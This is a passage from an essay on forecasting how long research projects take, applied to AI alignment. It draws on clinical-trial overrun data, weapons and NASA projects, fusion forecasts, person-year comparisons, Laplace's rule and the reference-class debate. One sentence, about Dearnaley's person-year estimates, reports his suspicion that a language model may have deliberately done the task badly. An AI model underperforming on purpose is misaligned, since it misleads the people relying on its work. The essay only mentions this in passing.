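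The result depends heavily on which kind of figure the planner adds up. The last column of the table gives the chance of finishing both stages within the summed estimate if their durations vary independently.

| Figure added | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Sum | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 10% |
| Median | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 42% |
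| Mean | 4.1 years | 6.9 years | 11 years | 62% |
| Duration with a 90% chance of being enough | 8.4 years | 13.9 years | 22.3 years | 93% |

A planner who adds the median durations of the two stages is more likely than not to finish late, even though each stage is as likely to finish early as late. The true median for the project is a little over nine years. A planner who adds the most likely durations has one chance in ten of finishing on time. In Jørgensen's survey, 27% of the software developers meant the most likely time by their estimates. Adding cautious figures gives a total that is too long, because both stages are unlikely to go badly at once. In *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call such mistakes the summation fallacy and point out that only means can safely be added. Means add correctly even when one cause, such as a shortage of money, delays every stage.

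Splitting the plan into more stages can make the estimate worse. If ten independent stages replace the two, each with a median of 0.8 years and the same σ, the medians still add up to 8 years and the mean is still 11, but the chance of finishing within 8 years falls from 42% to roughly one in six. With ten stages, a few are almost certain to run long, and the quick ones usually can't save enough time to make up for them. This may be why Bernhardsson's careful sums were less accurate than his gut feeling.

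The least certain stage matters most, and Bernhardsson advises planners to look for it first. In the two-stage project, increasing σ for the second stage from 0.8 to 1.5 leaves that stage's median at five years but raises its mean from 6.9 to 15.4 years. Refining the estimate for the first stage would then be mostly wasted effort.

A project that needs every one of several parallel strands should also expect to take much longer than the typical strand, because it has to wait for the slowest. If the 25 years in Soares's toy model are only the median for each of the four parallel strands, and the strands vary independently, the chance that all four are done in 25 years is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in sixteen. With σ at 0.8, the median wait for the slowest strand is about 56 years. If any one strand would be enough, running several shortens the wait instead.

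### Unknown steps and convenient assumptions

All of these sums assume that the planner knows what the stages are. The students in the experiments did, since everybody knows roughly what an essay or a tax return involves. A research plan leaves out the steps nobody has thought of yet, which in effect counts them as taking no time. If a plan lists five steps and the work turns out to need eight of the same length, the overrun ratio is 1.6 even when the estimates for the five are perfect.

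Plans also tend to assume that each approach will work. Suppose an approach takes two years to try and has a one in three chance of succeeding, and the researchers have plenty of equally good alternatives if it fails. On average they will need three attempts, which take six years, but the plan allows only two years. Adding a margin for slow progress won't cover most of the four extra years, because they are spent starting again with other approaches.

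Planners can also come to believe something because their plan needs it to be true. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong and designs exercises in reasoning, asked people to work out a full solution to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making any move. They repeatedly made optimistic assumptions about how a level worked because their plan depended on them and they couldn't see another plan. These assumptions were often wrong. The players had thought about the doubtful point and talked themselves into the convenient answer, which is a different mistake from forgetting a step.

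The exercises are anecdotes, with no control group. One reader objected that they could equally be a reason to distrust arguments that AI will end in disaster, since those arguments also reason abstractly about an unfamiliar subject. Another replied that the players had erred in the direction that let them keep their plans, and that this is a reason to demand more evidence for plans in particular. The reply seems right, though someone attached to a pessimistic theory could protect it in the same way.

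A player who sees only one possible route through a puzzle has some reason to think it works, because the puzzle has a solution. An alignment researcher has no such guarantee, so she has less excuse for assuming that her only plan will work. She can at least list the assumptions the plan depends on and estimate the probability of each before considering what would happen to the plan without it. If there are four independent assumptions, each 80% likely to hold, the plan as written has a 41% chance of working, and its completion date applies only in that case.

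## How late research projects run

Most records of late projects come from construction and software, where people usually know from the start that the project is possible. There are fewer records for research. The best are of clinical trials, because many medical journals publish a trial only if researchers entered it in a public registry, along with the date they expected to finish. Anyone can later compare that date with the actual one.

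### Clinical trials

*Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment in Randomized Clinical Trials in Surgery* (Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues, 2023) compares the planned and actual durations of 2,542 trials registered between 2010 and 2014. The median planned duration was 22 months. By October 2021, 20.4% of the trials had finished on time, 49.6% had finished late, 21.5% had been abandoned, and 8.5% were still running past their planned end. The trials that finished late took a median of 1.67 times their planned duration, and the middle half of them took between 1.3 and 2.4 times.

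Adding the trials that finished on time lowers the median to about 1.4 times the planned duration. But a team planning a trial doesn't know whether it will finish, so its estimate should include the unfinished trials. If the abandoned and still-running trials count as later than the rest, the median for all 2,542 is about 1.9 times. (Both medians are interpolated from the published quartiles.) For a two-year plan, the median finish is about 3.8 years with the unfinished trials and 2.8 years without them.

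Researchers were slow to give up on failing trials. The abandoned trials had a median target of 90 patients and a median enrolment of seven, yet the teams typically stopped slightly after their planned finish date. A trial that will never finish can therefore look merely late throughout its planned duration.

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked investigators how likely their trials were to close on time, since a registered closing date doesn't show how confident anyone was of meeting it. They emailed the principal investigators (the researchers in charge) of 4,443 newly registered trials in many fields of medicine, and 740 replied. By the time of the analysis, 536 of these trials had reached their closing dates. Their investigators had given them an average chance of 72%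 of closing on time, and a third had been at least 90% sure, but only 13.4% of the trials closed on time.

The investigators were also poor at predicting which trials would be late. When a punctual trial was paired at random with a late one, the investigators had given the punctual trial the higher probability of being on time in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. In Buehler's study, by contrast, thesis students who predicted later finishes did tend to finish later. The investigators were better at predicting whether their treatment would show a statistically significant benefit, with an equivalent figure of 76%.

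Investigators' forecasts of whether their trials would close on time were less accurate than always answering 27%, the share of similar trials that did. Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. The investigators scored 0.52, while always answering 27% scored 0.14 and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

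Only one investigator in six replied. Those who did had no reward for accuracy, and some may have wanted to sound confident about their own trial, so their private expectations were perhaps a little less optimistic. The 27% is probably too high as well, because it comes from trials that had closed by December 2019 and leaves out slow ones that were still open.

*Are Phase III Clinical Trials Really Consistently Behind Schedule?* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2016), an analysis of drug companies' trials, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that two thirds of 1,787 Phase III trials, the large studies that usually come last before approval, finished within 10% of their original estimated length, and nearly 80% finished within 25%. But the sample contains only trials that started in 2008 or later and finished by 2013. A trial planned to take two years from January 2012 would be included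 only if it finished on time, so the sample omits an unknown number of the worst overruns.

Companies may still have some real advantage. Shadbolt and colleagues, who included slow trials, found that company-sponsored trials were no more likely than others to finish on time, at about 20% each. But late company-sponsored trials overran by a median of 49%, compared with 72% for other late trials.

### Finishing on time by doing less

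Researchers can also meet a date by shrinking the project. Of the 519 surgical trials that finished on time, 149 had enrolled fewer patients than planned, so only 14.6% of all the trials finished on time and at full size. Trials that missed their enrollment target fell short by a median of 31%. A shortfall that large may keep a trial from detecting a treatment's real benefit.

Public funders in the UK often give clinical trials more time. In *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials*, Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2013) looked at 73 trials that two funding bodies had supported between 2002 and 2008. Of these, 45% received an extension, nearly always of time and sometimes also of money. Only 55% recruited as many patients as planned, and trials with extensions were no more likely to reach their target than those without. Both figures were better than in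 1994–2002, when 53% received extensions and 31% met their targets. We can't calculate an overrun ratio from these figures because they don't include the length of the extensions.

The researchers changed the recruitment target in 14 of the 73 trials, and in nine of those they lowered it. Changes like these can make a record look much better than it is. *Opportunities and challenges of delivering digital clinical trials* reports on 50 British trials in mental health and neurology, of which 20 met their original target in time. Another 23 had their target revised, and 14 of those met the new one. Someone who compared results only with the latest targets would count 34 successes instead of 20.

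A research programme without a numerical target like a clinical trial's patient count is even easier to scale down, because nobody can measure the reduction. A group might set out to explain how a whole class of AI models works, publish a paper on one small model by the deadline, and list the project as finished on time.

### Weapons, industrial laboratories and spacecraft

The oldest systematic figures come from RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early official predictions with results for ten weapon systems. On average the systems took 1.5 times as long as predicted, with a range of 1.1 to 2.5, and entered service two years late. The errors were this large even though Marshall and Meckling had chosen among the available dates to keep them small.

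They warned that correcting for the average would still leave a lot of error. Multiplying every prediction by 1.5 would have been about right for four of the ten systems. The worst one was predicted to take a little over three years but took more than eight, so even the corrected date would have been over three years too early.

Some of these predictions were insincere. Contractors wanted the work, the armed services wanted support from Congress, and neither faced much of a penalty for missing a date.

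Marshall and Meckling also found that predicted dates and costs tended to be less accurate for more ambitious projects, though they give figures only for production costs. They asked technical experts to grade 22 systems by the size of the technical advance each needed, and two analysts independently adjusted the cost figures for inflation and output. Depending on the analyst, systems needing a small advance cost 1.3 or 1.4 times the early estimate, and those needing a large one cost 3.4 or 5.0 times the early estimate.

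Even the ambitious systems mostly used ideas that somebody had already tested. Marshall and Meckling studied only what they called operational development, such as designing a jet aircraft, and left out exploratory work, such as inventing the jet engine. They did this to keep the subject manageable, and remarked that experts had often failed to foresee what new ideas would lead to. Much of Wentworth's plan is exploratory work.

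Company laboratories kept better records of money than of time. In *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, Meadows and Marquis (1968) compiled data on 144 projects from five of these laboratories. In one chemical laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their cost estimates, and three quarters cost no more than 2.4 times the estimate. Projects suggested by the laboratory's researchers cost 2.2 times the estimate on average, compared with 1.27 times for those requested by customers. Meadows and Marquis thought this was because customers wanted modest changes to existing products, while researchers proposed harder problems.

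Cost ratios can't be used in place of time ratios. The RAND weapons overran their production costs by much more than their schedules, with average cost ratios of 2.4 or 3.2 after adjustment. But the industrial data do show that failed projects overran their budgets by more than successful ones, so a history of only the products that reached the market would make the laboratory's estimates look more accurate than they were.

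Meadows and Marquis also cite a 1967 study by Rubin of 37 government-sponsored development projects, some of which used PERT, a method of charting how tasks depend on each other. Overruns occurred in 40% of the projects with PERT and 71% of those without it. This is weak evidence that PERT reduces overruns, because well-run laboratories may have been more likely to adopt it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits NASA's major projects for Congress every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026) puts the combined delay of the 18 projects in development at 14 years, an average of about nine months each. Some delays were much longer. An experimental quiet supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years after its original date, and NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA developed with India, launched in July 2025, more than two and a half years late. NASA had by then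 moved the official date for both to October 2024, and measured from that date the aircraft was only a year late and the satellite nine months.

NASA sets a project's original date only after technology development and preliminary design are complete, and it includes spare time for problems. Delays measured from that date therefore exclude any that occurred while engineers were still working out how to do the job. A project can also fall behind without being officially late. When NASA halted construction of a new launch tower in February 2026, the contractor was behind schedule, but NASA had not reported any delay.

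The combined delay is a poor guide to whether NASA is getting better at planning, since it changes whenever a project enters or leaves the list. It fell from 20.9 years to 14.5 in GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), mainly because two projects that were each four years late had left. The supersonic aircraft, NISAR and the Orion crew capsule will soon leave too, which will remove about nine and a half of the present 14 years.

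According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), most of the projects that finished development since 2009 avoided significant cost overruns, but three of the 53 projects it analysed accounted for almost half of the total cost overrun. The median overrun is therefore useful to a planner who wants to know what usually happens, but a funder who has to pay for the whole portfolio needs the mean.

### Fusion power

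Fusion is the best-known example of research that runs later than forecast. According to Power Magazine, the US Atomic Energy Commission said in the 1950s that commercial fusion was 25 years away. An article from February 1968, excerpted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, predicted power within 30 years. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), which plots published forecasts by year, reports that there is still no working plasma fusion reactor. The overrun ratio is therefore at least 2.6 for the 1950s forecast and at least 1.9 for the 1968 one, and both will rise until somebody builds a commercial plant.

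In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) draws on 60 years in the field. He recalls that when the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was predicted to be ten years away. After 20 years the prediction was 20 more years, and after 30 it was 30 more. This is one physicist's memory of many briefings, offered partly as a joke, but it is the pattern to expect if people extrapolate from their progress and always feel about half finished.

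Newer ventures have also missed dates. In 2010 the director of the National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, said its design could produce clean fusion power "this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*. In *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, Manheimer (2024) quotes a forecast that the company Tri Alpha would have a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and a 2014 claim that Lockheed would have a small prototype in five years.

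These quotations aren't a fair sample. Manheimer expects every fusion start-up to fail and was collecting predictions that had already failed. Many of the forecasters were seeking money, and some may have assumed budgets that never came. Fusion is famous because it is late, so treating it as a typical hard problem partly builds a long delay into the estimate. It does show that an experienced field can be wrong in the same direction for decades, even though its members know its reputation for lateness.

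### Projects that finish early

The Human Genome Project is the standard example of a research project that finished early. It began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, after 12.5 years, or about 0.83 of the planned time.

Biologists already had a method for reading DNA when the Human Genome Project began, so they never had to wait for a breakthrough that the rest of the work depended on. Because they could divide the genome among laboratories in several countries, more money and machines sped up the work. The machines also became much faster and cheaper during the project, and from 1998 there was a private competitor.

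The choice of endpoint also helped the Human Genome Project meet its schedule. The 2003 sequence left out roughly 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that researchers couldn't read with the technology of the time. Another group published the missing part in 2022. The omission only slightly reduced the sequence's value to most biologists, but the complete sequence took more than 31 years, about 2.1 times the planned duration.

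NASA had a smaller success with IMAP, a probe to study the edge of the solar system, which launched in September 2025, three months ahead of its official date. Routine medical studies can also finish on time when the deadline is generous. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies of drugs already on sale. Seventeen finished within the four or six years that the regulator allowed, and the other seven ran over by an average of 2.3 years because they had trouble enrolling patients. The average study took 3.8 years, so many had time to spare.

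Practice with the same kind of project also seems to improve estimates. The article in Applied Clinical Trials found that companies' estimates became more accurate with each trial they had run in the same area of medicine, up to about 30 trials. Experience in other areas helped much less. In *Accrual to a randomised trial of adjuvant whole brain radiotherapy*, only four of 17 hospitals predicted their recruitment to within 50%, but those that checked their patient records were more accurate than those that relied on memory. Alignment groups can keep records, but hardly any will complete 30 similar projects.

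### Which projects and dates get recorded

All of these records consist mostly of funded projects. Short estimates can help a project win funding, so the records probably include too many of them. Researchers whose schedules looked too long may have been accurate, but their estimates can't be checked if their projects were never funded. A correction based on funded projects may therefore be too large for an estimate that didn't have to compete for funding, such as Wentworth's private one.

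Leaving out abandoned projects has the opposite effect. Young, Raftery and colleagues (2013) reviewed 125 British trials in *Do NIHR health technology assessment randomised clinical trials perform as well as expected?* and excluded five that researchers had abandoned. The review covered only trials with a report in the funder's journal series, so it also missed any that ended without one. Abandoned trials made up more than a fifth of the surgical registry, which keeps them on record.

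It is hard to say which of these biases is larger, because hardly anyone has recorded what researchers privately expected before they applied for funding. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues comes closest, and it suggests that much of the optimism in official dates is sincere, or at least that researchers keep it up in a short academic survey that has no bearing on their funding.

### The ratios side by side

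The table includes only records that give a ratio for time. "Known" in the last column means that people had a workable method when they made the prediction.

| Projects | Who predicted, and when | Overrun ratio | Never finished | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,542 surgical trials (Shadbolt and colleagues) | Researchers, at registration | Median 1.67 for late finishers, middle half 1.3–2.4; about 1.4 for all finishers | 21.5% abandoned, 8.5% still running | Known |
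| 1,787 company drug trials (Applied Clinical Trials) | Companies, within three weeks of enrolling the first patient | 0.9–1.1 for two thirds of them | Left out | Known |
| Ten weapon systems (Marshall and Meckling) | Official estimates, early in development | Mean 1.5, range 1.1–2.5 | Left out | Mostly known |
| Human Genome Project | Its planners, around 1990 | 0.83 | Finished, with about 8% of the genome missing | Known |
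| Commercial fusion (Power Magazine) | US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950s | At least 2.6 | Unfinished | Open question |
| Fusion power (Science News) | A report in 1968 | At least 1.9 | Unfinished | Open question |

NASA's spacecraft and the industrial laboratories' product improvements also used known methods, although some of the laboratories' own ideas were closer to open questions. The fusion forecasts are the only ones that clearly concern a goal nobody knew how to reach, and they give only a minimum for the ratio.

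The clinical trials differ from research into open questions because the researchers know how to find out whether the treatment works, even though they don't know the answer beforehand. A trial that shows a treatment to be useless is still finished. A test of whether one training method makes a model behave better can likewise finish on schedule with a negative result. But if the goal is a method that works on superintelligent systems, a negative result means the researchers have to try something else.

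## Choosing past projects to compare alignment with

Anyone who wants an outside view of alignment research has to choose between records of how far similar projects overran their forecasts, such as the surgical trials, and records of how long similar problems took in total, regardless of the forecasts.

An overrun ratio is useful only to someone who already has an inside-view estimate. For example, multiplying Wentworth's estimate of eight years by the surgical trials' ratio of 1.9 gives about fifteen years. The past projects don't have to resemble alignment closely if the forecasters were in a similar position, with similar incentives and a similar idea of how to do the work. But if the original estimate left out half the problem, the multiplied one is still an estimate for the wrong problem.

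People can use a record of how long past projects took without a forecast, so it suits outsiders and fields without a plan. Seymour Fox used one for the curriculum team without needing to know what the other teams had predicted. But this is hard to do for alignment, because the past problems have to be similar in size and difficulty and the record has to include the ones nobody has solved.

### Counting person-years

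Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley (2026) tried to quantify the scale by estimating how much work had gone into each of the middle three.

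| Field | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley then asked how far the two finished fields had got by the time as much work had gone into them as has now gone into alignment. Work on steam engine safety reached a total of 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics but at least three quarters of the detailed work was still to be done. The total reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when the work was close to finished, and 27,000 at about the time it was finished. Very few alignment researchers would say they are nearly done, so Dearnaley concluded that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines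 safe.

Rocketry passed the same totals between 1945 and 1954. In 1945 German V-2 rockets could fly 200 miles, and even in 1954 most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. Dearnaley feels that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1954, and so will probably take less work than Apollo. He reasons that investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AGI, while nobody was betting on Moon rockets in 1954. That reason seems weak, since investors may be betting mostly that companies can build AGI.

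Language models produced most of these figures. Dearnaley asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for rough estimates of the work on steam engines, rockets and P versus NP. He asked several models about alignment, and their estimates differed widely even though most started from the same published survey of the field. Claude gave one estimate of 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and ChatGPT gave one of 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap beyond the models' different allowances for people the survey had missed, and he considered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. He took the lowest and highest of all the estimates and added some related work on how language models learn.

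The choice of whom to count matters at least as much. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years for steam engines. The other rows of Dearnaley's table add up to between 2,600 and 9,500, and alignment may already have taken more work than that. His rocketry figure covers all the work of getting to the Moon, because he found safety too hard to separate from the rest, but his alignment figure leaves out the work of building AI. This makes alignment look smaller relative to Apollo than it would if he had counted both in the same way.

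In the discussion of *How hard a problem is alignment*, a reader objected that a person-year of research achieves more now than it did in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. Dearnaley agreed, but replied that his guess about how much of alignment is finished already allows for this, because it comes mainly from the last five years of progress. The objection still applies to the comparison with steam engines. If one modern person-year is worth three old ones, alignment has had the equivalent of 30,000 person-years rather than 10,000 and is still far from finished, which would make it harder, relative to steam engines, than the table suggests.

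### Ten to twenty per cent done

Dearnaley's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious detailed work that AI might soon help with. If the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years spent so far are 10% of the work, the total is 36,000 to 270,000, which does fall between the figures for steam engines and Apollo.

To see whether researchers would finish in time, he assumed the field keeps growing by 20% a year and set a target of five years, since he hopes AGI is at least that far off. At that growth rate, the total work done will be about 2.5 times what it is now. A field that is 10% done would then be 25% done, and one that is 20% done would be 50% done. If growth rose immediately to 50% a year, the total would quadruple, so the field would be 40% or 80% done. He concluded that the field is very likely to miss the target, though not by a ludicrous margin. He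 wants the field to grow faster and would also like to gain more time before superintelligence.

Extending the same calculation forward, the remaining work takes about 13 years at 20% growth if 10% of it is already done, and 9 years if 20% is. At 50% growth, it takes about 7.5 and 5.5 years. These estimates are probably too short, because they treat all the work as divisible and the last tenth as no harder than the first. Dearnaley himself expects a long final stage in which researchers know what to do but are still reducing the chance of failure.

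These dates depend only on the growth rate and the share of the work already finished, not on the person-year totals, and the share is an inside-view judgment. To finish in five years at 20% growth, the field would already have to be 40% done, and Dearnaley is "rather certain" that it isn't. Someone who disagreed with him would reach the opposite conclusion from the same historical data.

A genuine outside view would instead take the total from a past project. The next table shows how many years alignment would need to match each project's total if the field grew by 20% a year.

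| Past project | If alignment has had 3,600 person-years | If 10,000 | If 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 8–12 years | 2–6 years | Under a year |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 37–38 years | 32 years | 26–27 years |

Comparing alignment with the steam engine implies that it will be finished in roughly the time Dearnaley wants, while comparing it with Apollo implies that it is a generation away. If the field kept growing until then, it would employ over 600,000 people, so growth would probably slow long before. The choice of past project affects the estimate more than the dispute over how many person-years have gone into alignment so far does, even though the highest figure is more than seven times the lowest.

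P versus NP has no row in the table because nobody knows how much work it will take. Dearnaley guessed 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, and called the guess very arbitrary. That is about as much as steam engine safety needed, but few people can work on P versus NP, so years are a better measure of its difficulty than person-years. He thinks alignment is comparable to P versus NP only if most current work turns out to be useless for superintelligence and the solution needs an abstract idea that hardly anyone is working on. He doubts both, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another. Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being an Apollo-sized problem, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he says it could be close.

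### A rule for problems with no close parallel

Forecasters sometimes use a rule based only on a problem's age. If a problem has been open for *t* years, the chance that somebody solves it within the next *n* years is *n*/(*t* + *n*). When *n* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining wait equals the time the problem has already been open.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives this from Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of success in repeated trials. Under that rule, after *k* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is a product of such fractions, and most of the terms cancel to leave (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1).

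When the data are a stretch of time, it is unclear what counts as a trial. In Sevilla and Erdil's example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and someone wants the chance of another ten without one. If a trial is a decade, the answer is 2/3. If a trial is a year, it is 11/21, or about 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half. They recommend using this limit, because the answer shouldn't depend on the length of a trial. If nothing has happened for *t* years, the limit gives a chance of *t*/(*t* + *n*) that nothing happens in the next *n* years, and subtracting this from one gives the rule.

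The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that the moment at which we observe something isn't special. If we are equally likely to observe it at any point in its lifetime, there is an even chance that it is in the second half. The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that this reasoning doesn't lead to any prediction from a thing's present age, and that nothing justifies using the formula indiscriminately. For example, the formula gives a 25-year-old a one in ten chance of living to 250, but what we know about human lifespans should override that estimate.

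For alignment, the result depends heavily on the chosen start date. Dearnaley counts from 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. One could also start in 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the field began to concentrate on such models.

| Start | Years so far | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 10 years | Median wait | Wait for a 90% chance |
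|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 25 | 17% | 29% | 25 years | 225 years |
| 2017 | 9 | 36% | 53% | 9 years | 81 years |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 56% | 71% | 4 years | 36 years |

The later dates give more hopeful answers. This is absurd if they were chosen because earlier work was on the wrong problem, since learning that 21 years of work had been wasted should not make anyone expect a solution sooner. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives chances that are too high in cases like this, when there is good reason to expect a long wait and people have been watching for only a short time. The 2001 row is therefore safer than the other two, though it too assumes that a solution exists and that somebody will eventually find it.

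The estimate changes again if we count effort instead of years. If the chance of a solution depends on person-years, the median solution comes when the total work so far has doubled. With effort growing 20% a year, that takes under four years, even if the work began in 2001, because so much of it is recent. This method suits work that can be divided among researchers. If most of the work has to be done in sequence, the median wait is 25 years again.

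A forecaster can get a less optimistic estimate from Laplace's rule of succession by starting from a lower chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, recommends basing that starting chance on similar past cases or common sense. A forecaster who uses past cases must still choose a reference class, even for a problem that seems to have no parallel.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

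Mathematics has the best records of open theoretical problems, because a conjecture has an exact statement and a proof settles it. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, uses a list of conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates when they were posed and resolved. It includes conjectures that were still open, counting each as having lasted at least until the date of the analysis. Conjectures were resolved at a roughly constant rate, with a half-life of about 100 years (117 in the fitted curve).

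*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) also started from Wikipedia and found usable dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 were closed. A constant 1% chance of being closed each year fitted most of the data reasonably well. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years but a half-life of only 69, so the two analyses disagree considerably despite similar sources. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions, including the log-normal, but had too few conjectures to tell which was best.

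With a constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for 25 years is as likely to be proved in the next ten years as one posed today. If alignment were a typical member of this class, its chance of being solved within ten years would be about 6% on Bergal's fitted curve and 10% on Hisano and Sornette's, regardless of when work on it began. The *n*/(*t* + *n*) rule gave 29% to 71%, depending on the start year.

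This record can also supply the starting chance that the rule lacks. A forecaster who begins with a chance of about 1% a year can add 100 imaginary years of failure to the real ones, which changes the chance of success in the next *n* years to *n*/(*t* + 100 + *n*). The chance of success within ten years is then 7% if the count starts in 2001 and 9% if it starts in late 2022. The start date makes little difference here, but only because the imaginary years outnumber the real ones. A forecaster who thought alignment was more like a ten-year engineering problem would add 10 imaginary years instead, and get 22% for the 2001 start or 42% for the 2022 start.

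Both analyses probably make conjectures look slower to resolve than they are. Conjectures proved within a few years seldom become famous enough for Wikipedia, and Hisano and Sornette found signs that many conjectures with moderate solving times were missing. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would bias the estimates in the other direction. The number of mathematicians has also grown so much that a rate averaged over centuries may not describe any single century. Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data could support any meaningful conclusion.

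Hisano and Sornette made a forecast anyway. In 2010 *New Scientist* had published an estimate, based on 18 solved problems, that there was roughly a 50% chance of someone settling P versus NP by 2024. Using only solved problems leaves out those that have stayed open for a long time. Hisano and Sornette's own figure was 41%, which seems to be the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem was posed. But by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11%, and the *n*/(*t* + *n*) rule would have given 23%. The problem was still open after 2024. One outcome can't show which method is best, but the example shows how easily a forecaster can give the chance of a solution counted from when a problem was posed, when the question is about the years that remain.

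Nuño Sempere (2023) began a better test in *Measure is unceasing*, listing 206 conjectures and the years when mathematicians posed them. The plan is to check after a few years whether Laplace's rule correctly predicted how many would be resolved. The results may now reflect AI progress as much as the rule's accuracy, because AI models solved over half of a set of research-level problems called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

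Mathematical conjectures are a plausible comparison for the theoretical half of Wentworth's plan, where progress may depend on a new concept. They are a poor comparison for training current models to behave better, which needs no proof and has many people working on it full time. Alignment also lacks a conjecture's exact statement, and its researchers are still doing some of the work, such as deciding what to ask, that mathematicians finish before anyone starts counting how long a conjecture has been open.

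### The dispute over reference classes

Every comparison so far has depended on a choice about what alignment resembles. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued since at least 2005 about whether such comparisons are informative for an event without precedent. They were debating when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would change the world, so not all of their arguments apply to how long a research project will take.

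Yudkowsky held that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought the method worked for Kahneman's curriculum because the reference class was obvious, and Fox could remember what had happened when other people tried nearly the same thing. Someone who has to invent a class and already has an answer in mind will tend to pick one that gives that answer. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that one can do statistics on any set of cases, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He suggested taking past predictions of events that the predictors called unprecedented, and checking how many came true and when. Yudkowsky thought this class was biased too, and asked why Hanson preferred it to an arbitrary one, such as predictions by people whose names end in N.

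Yudkowsky called the problem "reference class tennis" in a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One LessWrong writer had put belief in a coming technological singularity in the class of beliefs in a new world, good or evil, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared the singularity with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought much faster growth, and projected an economy that doubled every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone expecting business as usual would look far too conservative. Each class gives a different forecast, and nothing in the classes themselves shows which one to use.

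He contrasted this with a student who always plans to finish homework ten days early but always finishes one or two days before the deadline. Predicting when the student will finish the next assignment is like predicting the next ball from a barrel after seeing many balls drawn from it, because the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with an outside view. He thought inside and outside views differed only in degree, and that the two sides should compare how reliable their abstractions had been in the past.

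Yudkowsky's objection seriously weakens estimates based on total durations. Steam engine safety and Apollo differ more than a hundredfold in person-years, so a reference class containing both can't narrow the estimate much, and picking one of them means deciding in advance how hard alignment is. Dearnaley limited his freedom to pick comparisons by using ones Olah had already chosen. But Olah chose them to illustrate different levels of difficulty, so they aren't a sample from any population of projects.

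The objection is weaker against overrun ratios, because the reference class is then researchers' forecasts about their own projects, and thousands of those exist. An alignment researcher predicting when a project will finish is doing something other researchers have often done, even if the subject is new. The match still isn't close, because nearly all the forecasts with good records were for projects with a known method. That is a reason to expect larger errors in alignment than in clinical trials.

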